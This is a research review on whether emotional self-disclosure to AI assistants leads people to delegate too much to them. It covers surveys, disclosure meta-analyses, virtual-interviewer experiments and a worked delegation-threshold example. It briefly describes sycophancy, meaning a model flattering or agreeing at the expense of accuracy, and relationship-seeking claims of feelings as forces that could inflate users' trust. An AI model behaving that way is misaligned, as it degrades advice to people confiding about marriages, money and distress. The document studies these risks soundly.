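# Emotional self-disclosure to AI assistants and excessive delegation

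## The claim, its terms and what would make delegation excessive

Emotional self-disclosure to AI assistants means telling a chatbot or software agent about one's feelings, fears and private troubles. People confide in *companion apps* such as Replika and Character.AI, which are chatbots for friendship, romance or company. They also confide in *general-purpose assistants* such as ChatGPT and Claude, which handle many kinds of task. Some assistants can now also act for their users by sending messages, booking flights and making payments. This raises the question of whether confiding in an assistant leads people to give it more say over their decisions than its reliability warrants.

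Suppose a woman spends several weeks telling a general-purpose assistant about her failing marriage. She describes the arguments, her fear of living alone and a debt she has hidden from her sister. At first she wants only a listener. Later she asks whether she should bring up separation, and she thinks the answer over before she speaks to her husband. In the sixth week she asks the assistant to write and send him a message, to tell her sister, and to move her share of the couple's savings into a new account. She does not read the messages before they go out, and the assistant picks the amount and day of the transfer.

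Whether she has made a mistake depends on how well the assistant makes decisions of this kind and how much a bad one would harm her. It also depends on whether the weeks of confiding raised her opinion of the assistant more than they improved its decisions.

### The causal chain

The claim is a causal chain with four links. An assistant seems not to judge, so people tell it more. Telling it more makes them feel close to it and trust it. Trust leads them to follow its advice, and the habit of following its advice leads them to let it decide and act for them.

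| Step | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming non-judgment | The impression that a listener will not think badly of the speaker | She expects no shocked reaction to the debt |
| Self-disclosure | Telling another party personal information about oneself; *emotional* self-disclosure concerns feelings, fears and private troubles | She describes her fear of living alone |
| Closeness and trust | A sense of a bond, with a readiness to depend on the other party | She feels that the assistant knows her |
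| Reliance | Using or following an assistant's output while keeping the decision | She asks about separation, then makes up her own mind |
| Delegation | Letting the assistant make the decision or carry out the action | The assistant picks the amount and moves the money |

The first link depends on *fear of negative evaluation*, the worry about being judged badly by others that makes people hold back. Talking to a machine can relieve that fear even if someone reads the conversation later, so the user's impression of privacy matters more than how private the conversation is.

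Trust comes in two forms. *Cognitive trust* is a belief, based on reasons, that an assistant is competent and honest. *Emotional trust* is a feeling of security and comfort about relying on it, apart from any evidence of its competence. Six weeks of kind replies are good evidence that the next reply will be kind, but poor evidence of the assistant's skill at dividing a bank balance. The worry about over-delegation is largely that people treat evidence of kindness as evidence of competence.

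Two behaviours of AI systems could strengthen the middle of the chain. *Relationship-seeking behaviour* is an AI's attempt to build a bond with the user, for instance by claiming to have feelings or suggesting that it cares personally about the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is more troubling for this question because it can make the woman more comfortable with the assistant while making its advice about her husband worse.

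Even if every link in this chain holds, the overall effect can be small. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation at each step brings a rise of 0.3 standard deviations at the next. If nothing else connects the two ends, the total effect over four links is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008 standard deviations. Good evidence that people confide in machines is therefore weak evidence that confiding leads them to hand over their savings. The average effect could be this small even if every link is strong for a few people.

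### Reliance and delegation

Researchers distinguish reliance from delegation in different ways. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to software agents fails, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. It adds that vague instructions in ordinary language also give the agent considerable authority over how to do the task. For example, "Move my share of the savings" doesn't specify which day to move the money or how much the share is while a bill is pending. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a much broader definition, under which a person delegates by adopting an answer the AI proposes or by leaving its output unrevised. If delegation requires a transfer of authority, much of this is reliance, since the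 person sees the answer and can reject it.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that most research on trust in AI has kept the human as the decision maker, with the AI helping on tasks the researchers chose. Such experiments can show that people follow advice from an assistant they like, but not that they would let it send a message for them. The paper also describes a study that came closer to real delegation, in which 248 participants used a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how much people trusted the agent and how well that trust matched its performance.

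Neither reliance nor delegation is bad in itself. People rely on doctors and delegate to accountants, and someone who judges an AI more accurate than the alternatives has good reason to use it more. Delegation can also protect people from their own reactions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which participants committed themselves by handing their choices to constrained autonomous agents. They could not change course mid-game, so their emotional responses to what others did had less effect. Similarly, a person who sends angry messages late at night might do better with an assistant that sends a calm one in the morning. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also holds that emotional reliance on an AI is not inherently a problem. It separates this from emotional overreliance, which it defines through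 observable patterns in conversation.

### When delegation pays

A simple threshold separates delegation that pays from delegation that does not. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant makes a good decision. A good decision leaves the person better off by *G* than if she had decided for herself, and a bad one leaves her worse off by *L*. The average result of delegating is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and this is above zero only when

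*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In the marriage case, a good transfer spares the woman an unpleasant afternoon, while a bad one could leave the rent unpaid or start a legal fight. Let *G* be 1 and *L* be 9 (all numbers in this example are illustrative). The threshold is then 0.9. If the true *p* is 0.8, delegating yields 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, an average loss of 1.0.

The woman does not know the true *p*, though, so she acts on her own estimate. If weeks of sympathetic conversation have raised that estimate to 0.93, she reasons correctly from a wrong number that delegating will gain her 0.3 on average (0.93 × 1 − 0.07 × 9), and she delegates.

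The opposite case has the same stakes and covers the same six weeks, during which she has told the assistant that the rent leaves the joint account on the first of the month, that her husband reads his messages at work, and that her sister hates hearing news second-hand. These facts help the assistant decide well. If they raise the true *p* from 0.8 to 0.92, delegation brings an average gain of 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.2. Her estimate of 0.93 is now nearly right, and she would lose that gain by refusing to delegate. Disclosure can change both her estimate and the true chance, so the outcome depends on whether confiding raises her trust faster than it raises the assistant's reliability.

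People can also delegate too little. In *algorithm aversion*, people who see a system make a few errors lose more trust in it than the evidence justifies, and they turn down its help even when it outperforms them. A design that simply lowered everyone's trust would reduce excessive delegation but lead more people to reject useful help.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If a bad decision loses as much as a good one gains, the threshold is 0.5, and a person who puts the assistant's chance of deciding well at 0.93 when it is really 0.8 does no harm by delegating. If a bad decision loses 99 times as much as a good one gains, the threshold is 0.99, and neither figure is high enough. Inflated trust that is harmless when someone delegates the choice of a restaurant can be ruinous when they delegate moving their savings.

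Checking also changes the result, which is the practical reason to distinguish reliance from delegation. Suppose that the woman reads each message and transfer before approving it, that she catches three in four bad decisions and then decides for herself, and that checking takes her no time or effort. Only a quarter of the bad decisions now do damage. At a true *p* of 0.8, the average result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 9, a gain of 0.35, and the threshold falls to about 0.69. An assistant can therefore be useful as an adviser even if it is too unreliable to delegate to. This advantage disappears if she trusts it so much that she clicks "approve" without reading.

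A *value-laden decision*, such as whether to end a relationship, has no outside standard to score it against because the right answer depends on what the person cares about. For these decisions, *p* is the chance that the assistant picks what the person would endorse after reflection, and *L* may include their regret at not having made the choice themselves. *Excessive delegation* therefore covers delegation that the assistant's actual reliability does not justify or that the person would not endorse on reflection. It is narrower than disempowerment potential, which also includes conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or values.

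### Rival explanations

If people who confide in assistants also delegate more to them, the chain may be the reason, but at least three other explanations would fit the same pattern.

People who already trust an assistant may be more willing both to confide in it and to delegate decisions to it, so the two behaviors could rise together without either causing the other. An experiment can test this by randomly assigning people to confide in an assistant or to discuss something neutral with it. If prior trust is the whole explanation, the two groups should end up trusting the assistant and delegating to it equally.

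People may also delegate because assistants are competent or convenient. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* notes that reviews of automation research consistently identify perceived accuracy as a main source of trust and reliance. The woman may have seen the assistant handle her tax return well, or she may be busy and already have the program open. If competence or convenience explains her delegation, she should delegate more when the assistant has a better record or saves her more effort, and warm conversation should not increase her delegation when those are equal.

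The last rival explanation is distress, which could lead people both to confide and to delegate. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help, compared with nearly a third of users overall. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression among daily users. That survey measured general use rather than confiding, and the association cannot show whether low mood leads to AI use or the reverse.

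Distress could increase delegation without changing trust in the assistant. One long-standing account of automation holds that people weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves, and a miserable or exhausted person may have little self-confidence. In the worked example, if the woman's own decision would now turn out 2 points worse than before, *G* rises to 3 and *L* falls to 7, so the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Delegating to an assistant with a true *p* of 0.8 then brings an average gain of 1.0. If her low opinion of her own judgement is accurate, she is right to delegate. If distress has only made her underrate herself, delegating still brings an average loss of 1.0, even without inflated trust in the assistant.

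More than one of these explanations may be true of the same person, and the chain may operate alongside them. The evidence has to show how much confiding adds beyond what the other explanations account for.

### How many people confide

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half (49%) use chatbots. One in ten adults, or a fifth of chatbot users, use them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five do. Across all adults, 4% use chatbots for companionship, 42% to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. Pew asked whether people "ever" use a chatbot in these ways, so the figures include both people who have done so once and people who do so regularly.

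*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a figure that looks much larger than Pew's, classing 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The figure comes from a May 2026 survey by Elon University, for which Washington Post journalists helped write the questions. The label covers anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which 66% of the group reported. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, and 32% had discussed their feelings. That is about 10% and 9% of online adults, close to Pew's figure. Other estimates vary far more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%.

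In Elon's group, 39% tell AI things that they would not tell other people. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the illustrated report on the same survey, quotes a respondent who shares with AI "information I would not share with anyone else" because it does not judge. However, 17% of the group often or sometimes feel judged after using AI. Many also use it for serious decisions, with 41% having used it to help them explore financial questions and 31% family matters. Getting help to explore a question is reliance, but these figures do not show how many people let an assistant act for them.

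In Rainie and Husser's tables, confiding and trust also rise together. Among people who use AI daily, 53% tell it things they would not tell others, and 66% trust its information and advice completely or quite a lot. Among those who use it a few times a year, a small group of about 80 respondents, the shares are 14% and 11%. The chain would produce this pattern, but so would prior trust, competence and convenience, because people who find an assistant trustworthy or useful will use it more often.

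Comparing respondents by sociability is more informative. Among the least sociable, 47% tell AI things they would not tell other people, against 32% of the most sociable, and 47% feel emotionally connected to an AI tool, against 26%. Yet nearly equal shares of the two groups trust AI's information and advice (48% and 45%). The groups may differ in many other ways, but these results fit poorly with a version of the chain in which feeling close to an assistant leads people to believe it is competent. If closeness does lead people to delegate, it may do so through emotional trust, which a question about the quality of advice would mostly not measure.

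## Do people tell machines more than they tell people?

Many AI companion users in Elon University's survey tell AI things they would not tell other people. The survey does not show whether they disclose more to AI overall, because they may also tell people things they would not tell a chatbot. To find out, researchers have had a machine and a person ask people the same questions, or have kept the machine the same and changed who people believed was listening.

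### Why a machine might hear more

People who fear being judged may stay silent or answer less than truthfully. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, describe both as obstacles to honesty in medical interviews. A patient who drinks heavily might avoid the subject out of fear, or might report only half their drinks as a form of *impression management*, the effort to control how one appears to others.

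Gratch and colleagues argue that a listener can inhibit people just by being in the room, and also by judging each answer as they hear it. An old survey technique removes the immediate judgement while keeping the interviewer in the room. The respondent writes each answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. Respondents answer more honestly this way, although they know someone will open the envelope later. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone at home has no person in the room, and expects no immediate judgement as long as they believe nobody is reading along.

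Human listeners can also pass a secret on to other people they know. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of companion app users, one participant felt safer with Replika because it would never tell anyone in the participant's life. Participants in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) gave similar reasons and added that confiding in an AI does not burden the people around them. One of these participants held back less with an AI companion than with a therapist.

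These are the views of people who already like companion apps. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a broader group in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience, rate what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot and with a human listener, and choose between the two. On average, people expected the human to be more judgmental, with an effect size of 0.71 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). They also expected the AI to be slightly more confidential (0.17), but expected no difference in the quality of advice.

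The averages combine two groups with different expectations. People who chose the AI expected it to judge them less and advise them better, while people who chose the human rated the two listeners about equally on judgement. Many people therefore do not feel the attraction that the first link of the chain depends on, and those who do are the ones who choose the AI. People might also adjust their ratings to justify a choice, so Shi and colleagues asked for the choice first in some studies and the ratings first in others.

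### What holds people back

A secret typed into Replika won't spread as gossip among the user's friends, but the company that runs the app receives it. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* concludes that companion apps change the privacy risks of confiding but don't remove them. *Disclose with Care* (2026), on research interviews that chatbots conduct, notes that people withhold or misstate sensitive information when they worry about privacy or repercussions.

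The other obstacle is people's doubt that a machine can understand them. Shi and colleagues' participants expected more emotional support from a human than from an AI (effect size 0.43). When the researchers used all the ratings together to predict whom people would choose, expected support was the strongest predictor, closely followed by freedom from judgement.

Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short review of research on conversational interfaces, treats disclosure as a weighing of risks against benefits. A small example shows how the same person can prefer a machine for one subject and a friend for another. Take the woman with the failing marriage and the hidden debt, and suppose that being understood is worth 10 points to her. Her sister has an 80% chance of understanding and a 50% chance of judging her. She puts the assistant's chances at 50% and 10%. (All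 the numbers are illustrative.)

Being judged over the debt would subtract 12 points. Telling her sister is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 2 points, and telling the assistant is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 3.8, so she tells the assistant. If she only wants to complain about being tired at work, being judged would subtract 2 points. Telling her sister is then worth 7 points and telling the assistant 4.8, so she calls her sister. She prefers the assistant when being judged would subtract more than 7.5 points. Privacy worries raise that threshold. If the thought of a data leak takes 2 points off the value of telling the assistant about the debt, that option is worth 1.8 points, slightly less than telling her sister.

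On this account, whether people tell machines more than they tell other people depends on the subject, who they would otherwise talk to, and what they want from the conversation. Experiments that differ in these respects have produced different results, as expected.

### Fifty years of computer questionnaires

Psychiatrists were interviewing patients by computer decades before chatbots were common. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared computer forms with paper forms or face-to-face interviews. People disclosed more on the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the average person using a computer discloses more than about 63% of the people in the comparison group. Results varied widely between studies, and removing six outliers lowered the average to 0.21.

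Their breakdown shows where the difference came from:

| Studies compared | Extra disclosure on the computer (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| Computer against paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 |
| Less sensitive questions | 0.16 |
| Respondent alone at the computer | 0.26 |
| Other people present | 0.15 |
| Published 1969–1982 | 0.63 |
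| Published 1983–1986 | 0.28 |
| Published 1987–1991 | 0.44 |

The gap between computer and interviewer is three times the gap between computer and paper. Most of the computer's advantage over an interview therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which a paper questionnaire also does. The difference between respondents who were alone and those who were not is weaker evidence because it was not statistically significant.

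The effect also shrank over the years and was significantly smaller in studies from 1992 to 1994 than in those from 1987 to 1991. Weisband and Kiesler had expected this because they thought people would grow warier as they learned what computers could do with their answers. However, the effect was no smaller among students than among other adults, even though students generally knew computers better at the time. The effect may also have shrunk because computer forms had come to look more like paper ones.

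In *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, Gnambs and Kaspar (2014) later pooled 48 samples with 125,672 participants, mostly adolescents and young adults. They compared only computer and paper forms that people filled in themselves, and counted how many admitted to things such as drug use. The rate of admission was about 1.19 times as high on the computer, so if 10% of people admit to something on paper, roughly 12% admit to it on a screen. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for substance use. For delinquency and for being a victim of crime, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

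Being alone made a large difference in the American samples. With other factors held constant, Gnambs and Kaspar's model predicts a ratio of 1.61 when respondents fill in the survey alone and 1.18 when they do so in a group. The predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000 and then rose to 1.19 in 2005, so the effect did not fade steadily with familiarity.

Other questionnaires show no such gain. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a meta-analysis of tests of personality, psychological symptoms and the tendency to give flattering answers, found an overall difference between computer and paper of 0.01, which is practically zero. Computers seem to help people admit that they have used cocaine, but there is much less evidence that they change how people describe their character or state of mind, which is closer to what people tell an assistant.

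Forms also leave out most of what happens in a conversation. A form cannot reply, so people have no chance to feel understood and no reason to think it has an opinion of them.

### The virtual interviewer

In 2014, researchers at the University of Southern California tried to combine the privacy of a form with the warmth of an interviewer. Their system, SimSensei, showed an animated woman called Ellie who spoke with participants, nodded and offered phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". It predates today's language models, and Ellie's questions and replies came from a fixed library. She began with easy topics and moved on to symptoms. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, study says* (Abrams, 2014), the university's account of the work, lists some of the harder questions, including "What's something you feel guilty about?"

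Gratch and colleagues told some participants that Ellie was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her words. Regardless of what they had told participants, they had a hidden operator control Ellie in some sessions and let her run automatically in the rest. This let them compare the effect of believing that a person was listening with the effect of a person actually listening.

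The researchers recruited 239 adults through the classified advertising site Craigslist. They dropped 21 sessions because the operator had found out what the participant believed, and they dropped participants who, when asked afterwards, gave the wrong answer about who had controlled Ellie. This left 154 people, 77 for each belief. Nine automated sessions had failed for technical reasons, and the reported statistics imply that the analysis of impression management included about 145 people and the analysis of fear about 134.

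People who believed Ellie was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6) and scored lower on impression management (56.3 against 59.8), though the second difference was just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Whether a human or a computer actually controlled Ellie made no difference to either score. It affected only how usable people found the system, and they preferred the version with a hidden operator because the automatic one made more mistakes.

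The conference paper reports an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but its test statistic implies about 0.39, as do its averages and standard errors. A value near 0.4 is also closer to the 0.37 that Gratch and colleagues report for impression management.

Questionnaire scores show how people felt about disclosing, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more objective measures. The journal version of the study added some. Observers who watched the recordings rated people in the automated group as more willing to disclose, and an analysis of facial expressions found that the automated group showed sadness more intensely. One participant who thought someone was listening in told the researchers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

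The exclusions weaken the result. Apart from the 21 compromised sessions, the analysis left out roughly 64 people, mostly or entirely because they gave the wrong answer about who controlled Ellie. Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if everyone assigned stays in the analysis. People who doubted what the researchers told them may have differed from those who believed it, and that difference may not have been the same in both groups.

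The study's comparison is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Every participant talked to Ellie, and in the "human" condition an unseen stranger also watched and listened through a screen. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden audience inhibits people, but because nobody talked to a human interviewer face to face, it does not show that people would tell Ellie more than they would tell a kind doctor.

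### Chatbots against people

In *Digital Confessions*, Croes and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison by assigning 286 people to talk to either a human or a chatbot. In both cases, the partner showed either high or low empathy. People feared judgement less with the chatbot, as the mechanism predicts, but they did not rate their disclosures as any more intimate. They also trusted the human more. Of the factors measured, only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate the disclosures were.

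Lower fear of judgement therefore did not lead to deeper disclosure. Two effects may have cancelled out, as the chatbot seemed safer but the human seemed more worth confiding in. Alternatively, anonymity may matter more than fear of judgement. An anonymous speaker can tolerate a harsh listener because the listener can do nothing with the secret. Both chatbots and human strangers online can offer anonymity.

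A third possibility is that the experiment was too small. With 286 people split evenly between human and chatbot, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations. It would probably miss a difference of 0.2, the size that Weisband and Kiesler found between computers and paper. The result is therefore evidence against a large advantage for chatbots, but a small one is still possible. Ho, Hancock and Miner studied a separate question, whether confiding in a machine helps the speaker afterwards as much as confiding in a person.

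*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues that appears to contradict the Ellie study. Twenty-two adults talked to two identical chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, even though most suspected Sam was a chatbot too.

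The study is tiny, and participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The result also depends on how disclosure is measured. Participants used more words with Sam but more emotional language, both positive and negative, with Chatbot D12. They found the chatbot slightly friendlier, but rated neither as significantly more trustworthy.

### Talking to a stranger who forgets

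People sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they would not tell a friend, because they will never meet the stranger again. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could have the same appeal. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and the other as a companion that would remember and get to know the user. Each of the 127 participants talked to one version on two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies, films and food.

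When loneliness came up on the first day, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than with the companion (5.2). When the chatbot began with hobbies and left loneliness until the second day, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the second conversation more with the companion. Some participants said the easy topics had prepared them to open up. Others who talked to the companion kept their answers vague or left out names.

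The evidence that the framing changed what people disclosed is weak. Ratings of honesty were near the top of the scale for both chatbots, which left little room for the ratings to differ. People wrote more to the stranger about loneliness, an average of 86 words compared with 73, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both topics, comfort did not differ significantly between the chatbots either, so the result depends on one order of topics in conversations that typically lasted about three minutes.

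Cox and colleagues logged what everyone wrote, even to the "forgetful" chatbot, for technical checks and to count words, though they did not read it. Participants' comfort depended on what the chatbot told them about its memory, much as Gratch and colleagues' participants responded to what they believed about the operator. An assistant can therefore make people feel safe enough to confide without protecting what they say.

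### Why the results conflict

Telling people that a human is involved can discourage disclosure by adding an observer, which makes it riskier, or encourage disclosure by adding a sympathetic partner, which makes it more rewarding. In the Ellie experiment, it added an unseen observer who took in everything and replied only with Ellie's stock phrases. In the later experiment, it gave people a partner called Sam, whom they saw as more able to feel and act. In both experiments, what the researchers told people had an effect without any corresponding change in who was really replying.

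The topics differed too. Ellie asked about guilt and memories people wished they could erase, while Sam and Chatbot D12 asked about work and personal goals. Someone describing their career plans has little to be ashamed of, so they gain little from a listener that does not judge. An experiment by Pickard and Roster, described in Cox's review, fits this account. People were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated agent or a human interviewer.

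Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes: how comfortable people feel, how willing they are to talk, how much they write and how intimate their disclosures are. In three experiments on online marketing, Zhou and Li (2024), in *The Influence of Communicating Agent on Users' Willingness to Interact*, found that chatbots made people less concerned about how they came across and therefore more willing to interact. Croes and colleagues also found less concern, but no rise in intimacy. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, people who thought chatbots more intelligent felt closer to theirs but wrote fewer words to it. A study that measures only willingness can therefore support the mechanism even when a study of what people reveal would find no effect.

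Admitting a fact also differs from expressing a feeling. Someone who ticks "yes" beside a question about drug use needs no reply, but someone who describes feeling lonely in a marriage usually wants one, so doubts about whether the listener understands matter much more. The large meta-analyses mostly measure disclosure of facts, while people who confide in assistants often talk about feelings.

Language models could make people more or less willing to confide in a machine. A model that replies to what a person wrote may seem to understand them far better than Ellie did, which would make confiding more rewarding. But it may also seem human enough to have an opinion of them. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes two theories about a chatbot's appearance, that looking human may revive the fear of social risk and that a face may help people begin to open up. Zhou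 and Li cite an experiment in which people answered embarrassing questions less truthfully when the agent was more human-like, while *Disclose with Care* cites work in which people disclosed more to human-like chatbots.

Newer pooled research has not resolved this. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) combines 21 quantitative studies, but it examines what leads people to disclose to AI agents and what effects disclosure has, not whether people disclose more to an AI than to a person.

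The human in these experiments is also nearly always a stranger. Shi and colleagues asked people to imagine another participant in the study, and Ellie's supposed operator was a member of the research team. Outside the lab, the alternative to telling ChatGPT about a divorce is rarely a stranger. It may be a sister who knows the husband, and who can comfort the person more than a stranger could but also cause them more trouble. If so, the experiments understate both how much safer it is to confide in a machine and how much less comfort the machine offers.

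### When the non-judgment effect holds

The effect is most reliable when people disclose a specific, embarrassing fact while they are alone and believe nobody is listening. Both meta-analyses of sensitive questions found larger differences for more sensitive subjects, and Gnambs and Kaspar found a much larger difference when respondents were alone. People only have to believe that nobody is listening at that moment, as the sealed envelopes showed.

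It also holds better for people who worry a lot about what others think. Zhou and Li found that chatbots increased willingness to disclose by more among people with high *public self-consciousness*, a tendency to dwell on the impression one makes, and in conversations that called for sensitive information. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* cites a similar pattern among people talking to each other online, where those with high social anxiety disclosed more when they could see fewer of the other person's non-verbal cues.

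Machines' advantage in eliciting disclosure weakens or reverses when people mainly want to feel understood, when the subject is mild, or when they would have been anonymous with a human anyway. It may also change as the machine becomes familiar. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which people who used a virtual human repeatedly became more concerned with looking good, while people who used a text-based system became less concerned. Most experiments on conversation lasted minutes, and only trials that follow people for weeks can show which pattern today's assistants produce.

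The woman with the hidden debt meets most of these conditions on her first evening. She is ashamed and alone, and her sister could tell her husband. By the sixth week, she has told the assistant about her sister, her rent and her fears, and it no longer seems like a stranger to her. If she still tells it everything, relief from judgement may no longer be the main reason.

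## Does confiding in a machine create closeness and trust?

The woman with the hidden debt may start confiding in the assistant because it seems not to judge her. Telling it her secrets may make her feel closer to it and readier to depend on it, or she may feel relieved but think no differently of the program. Most research on this question borrows theories about how people grow close to one another.

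### How disclosure brings people together

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, holds that relationships develop as people disclose more to each other. Disclosure gains *breadth* as people cover more subjects and *depth* as they reveal more private things. In the theory's onion analogy, facts such as a person's job are in the outer layers, and their deepest feelings, especially painful ones, are at the core. The woman's disclosures gain breadth when she moves on from the arguments to talk about her sister and the rent, and depth when she admits that she is afraid of living alone.

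Disclosure and closeness could rise together for different reasons. In *Self-disclosure and liking*, Collins and Miller (1994) pooled earlier research and found evidence that people like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and like someone more as a result of confiding in that person. The causal chain holds only if people come to like or trust a listener because they confided in it. If the woman warms to the assistant because it talks about itself, or confides in it because she already liked it, her own confiding has not changed her opinion of it.

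Confiding might change her opinion of the assistant. She may feel relieved and give it the credit. She may also adjust her attitude to fit her behaviour, concluding that she must trust the assistant because she has told it about the debt.

This effect may be weaker on a screen. *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication* tested the same three effects among people communicating through computers. People liked those who disclosed to them, but the data did not support the other two effects, including the one the chain depends on, even though the listener was human. A single study cannot rule that effect out.

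### What the listener adds

According to the *intimacy process model*, an influential theory of close relationships, people who reveal something about themselves feel closer to the listener if the response seems understanding, accepting and caring. Disclosure that meets a cold or clumsy reply should create no closeness. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply research on human relationships to chatbots. They conclude that chatbots can respond in ways that people find supportive, and that this can produce a feeling of connection.

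Smith and colleagues see a bigger obstacle in chatbots' lack of needs for users to meet. Friends and partners grow closer partly by making sacrifices for each other, so this lack may limit how close people feel to a chatbot. It need not limit how much they depend on it, since people can also depend on an accountant without doing the accountant any favours.

In an experiment in *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, people rated a chatbot better when it responded to what they had told it than when it gave generic feedback. This reaction is partly reasonable, because an assistant must be able to follow the woman's account to advise her well.

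### An early experiment on confiding in a chatbot

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment on whether confiding in a chatbot helps people as much as confiding in a person. Ho describes it in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk about either their schedule for the day or a concern and how they felt about it. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a person wrote every reply because chatbots then could not respond well to feelings.

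The researchers measured emotional outcomes, such as whether people felt better, relational outcomes, such as how warm and likeable they found their partner, and a psychological outcome, self-affirmation (a sense of one's own worth). People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than people who described their schedules, and they felt more warmly towards their partner. People disclosed just as much, and benefited similarly, when they believed their partner was a chatbot rather than a person.

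This is good evidence that confiding can create warmth. The researchers decided who would confide, so prior liking cannot easily explain the difference. However, describing a worry also gives the listener more to sympathise with than listing appointments does, so the warmth may have come from receiving sympathy rather than from disclosing. The distinction matters to developers because they can change how an assistant replies more easily than they can change what people tell it.

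The finding that the label made no difference is weaker. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports a sample of 98 people, about 25 for each combination of topic and label. With groups that small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the labels in the benefit of talking about feelings only if that difference was at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Ho (2018) also reported in a doctoral dissertation that disclosure behaviour and future well-being did depend on whether the partner was a chatbot or a person.

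The experiment measured warmth and liking, not trust. People can like a listener without wanting its advice on their savings.

### Deep talk with a language model

Language models later let researchers run such experiments with machine-written text. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues studied 492 students in Germany using the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering the same questions. Some pairs made small talk, while others answered personal and emotional questions. The partner's answers came either from real students or from fictional ones that Google's PaLM 2 model had invented in February 2024. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness.

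In the first part of the study, all participants believed that their partner was human. They felt closer to the partner afterwards, but about equally close whether they had discussed personal questions or made small talk (4.17 against 4.06 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance). The researchers also estimated how much participants disclosed by counting words about themselves, their emotions and their social lives. In the personal conversations, people who disclosed more did not feel significantly closer to their partner. Both results fit poorly with the idea that people grow close to a listener by confiding in it.

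Telling people that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness after personal conversations from 4.17 to 3.72, but their closeness still rose by about one point during the roughly 15-minute exchange.

Kleinert and colleagues prepared every answer in advance, so none of the answers responded to what participants revealed. If the intimacy process model is right, confiding in an assistant that replies to each message should create more closeness than this experiment suggests.

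The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game in which people could send real money to their partner. Nearly half sent the maximum, which left too little variation to tell who trusted their partner more, so the researchers did not analyse the results.

### When the machine confides too

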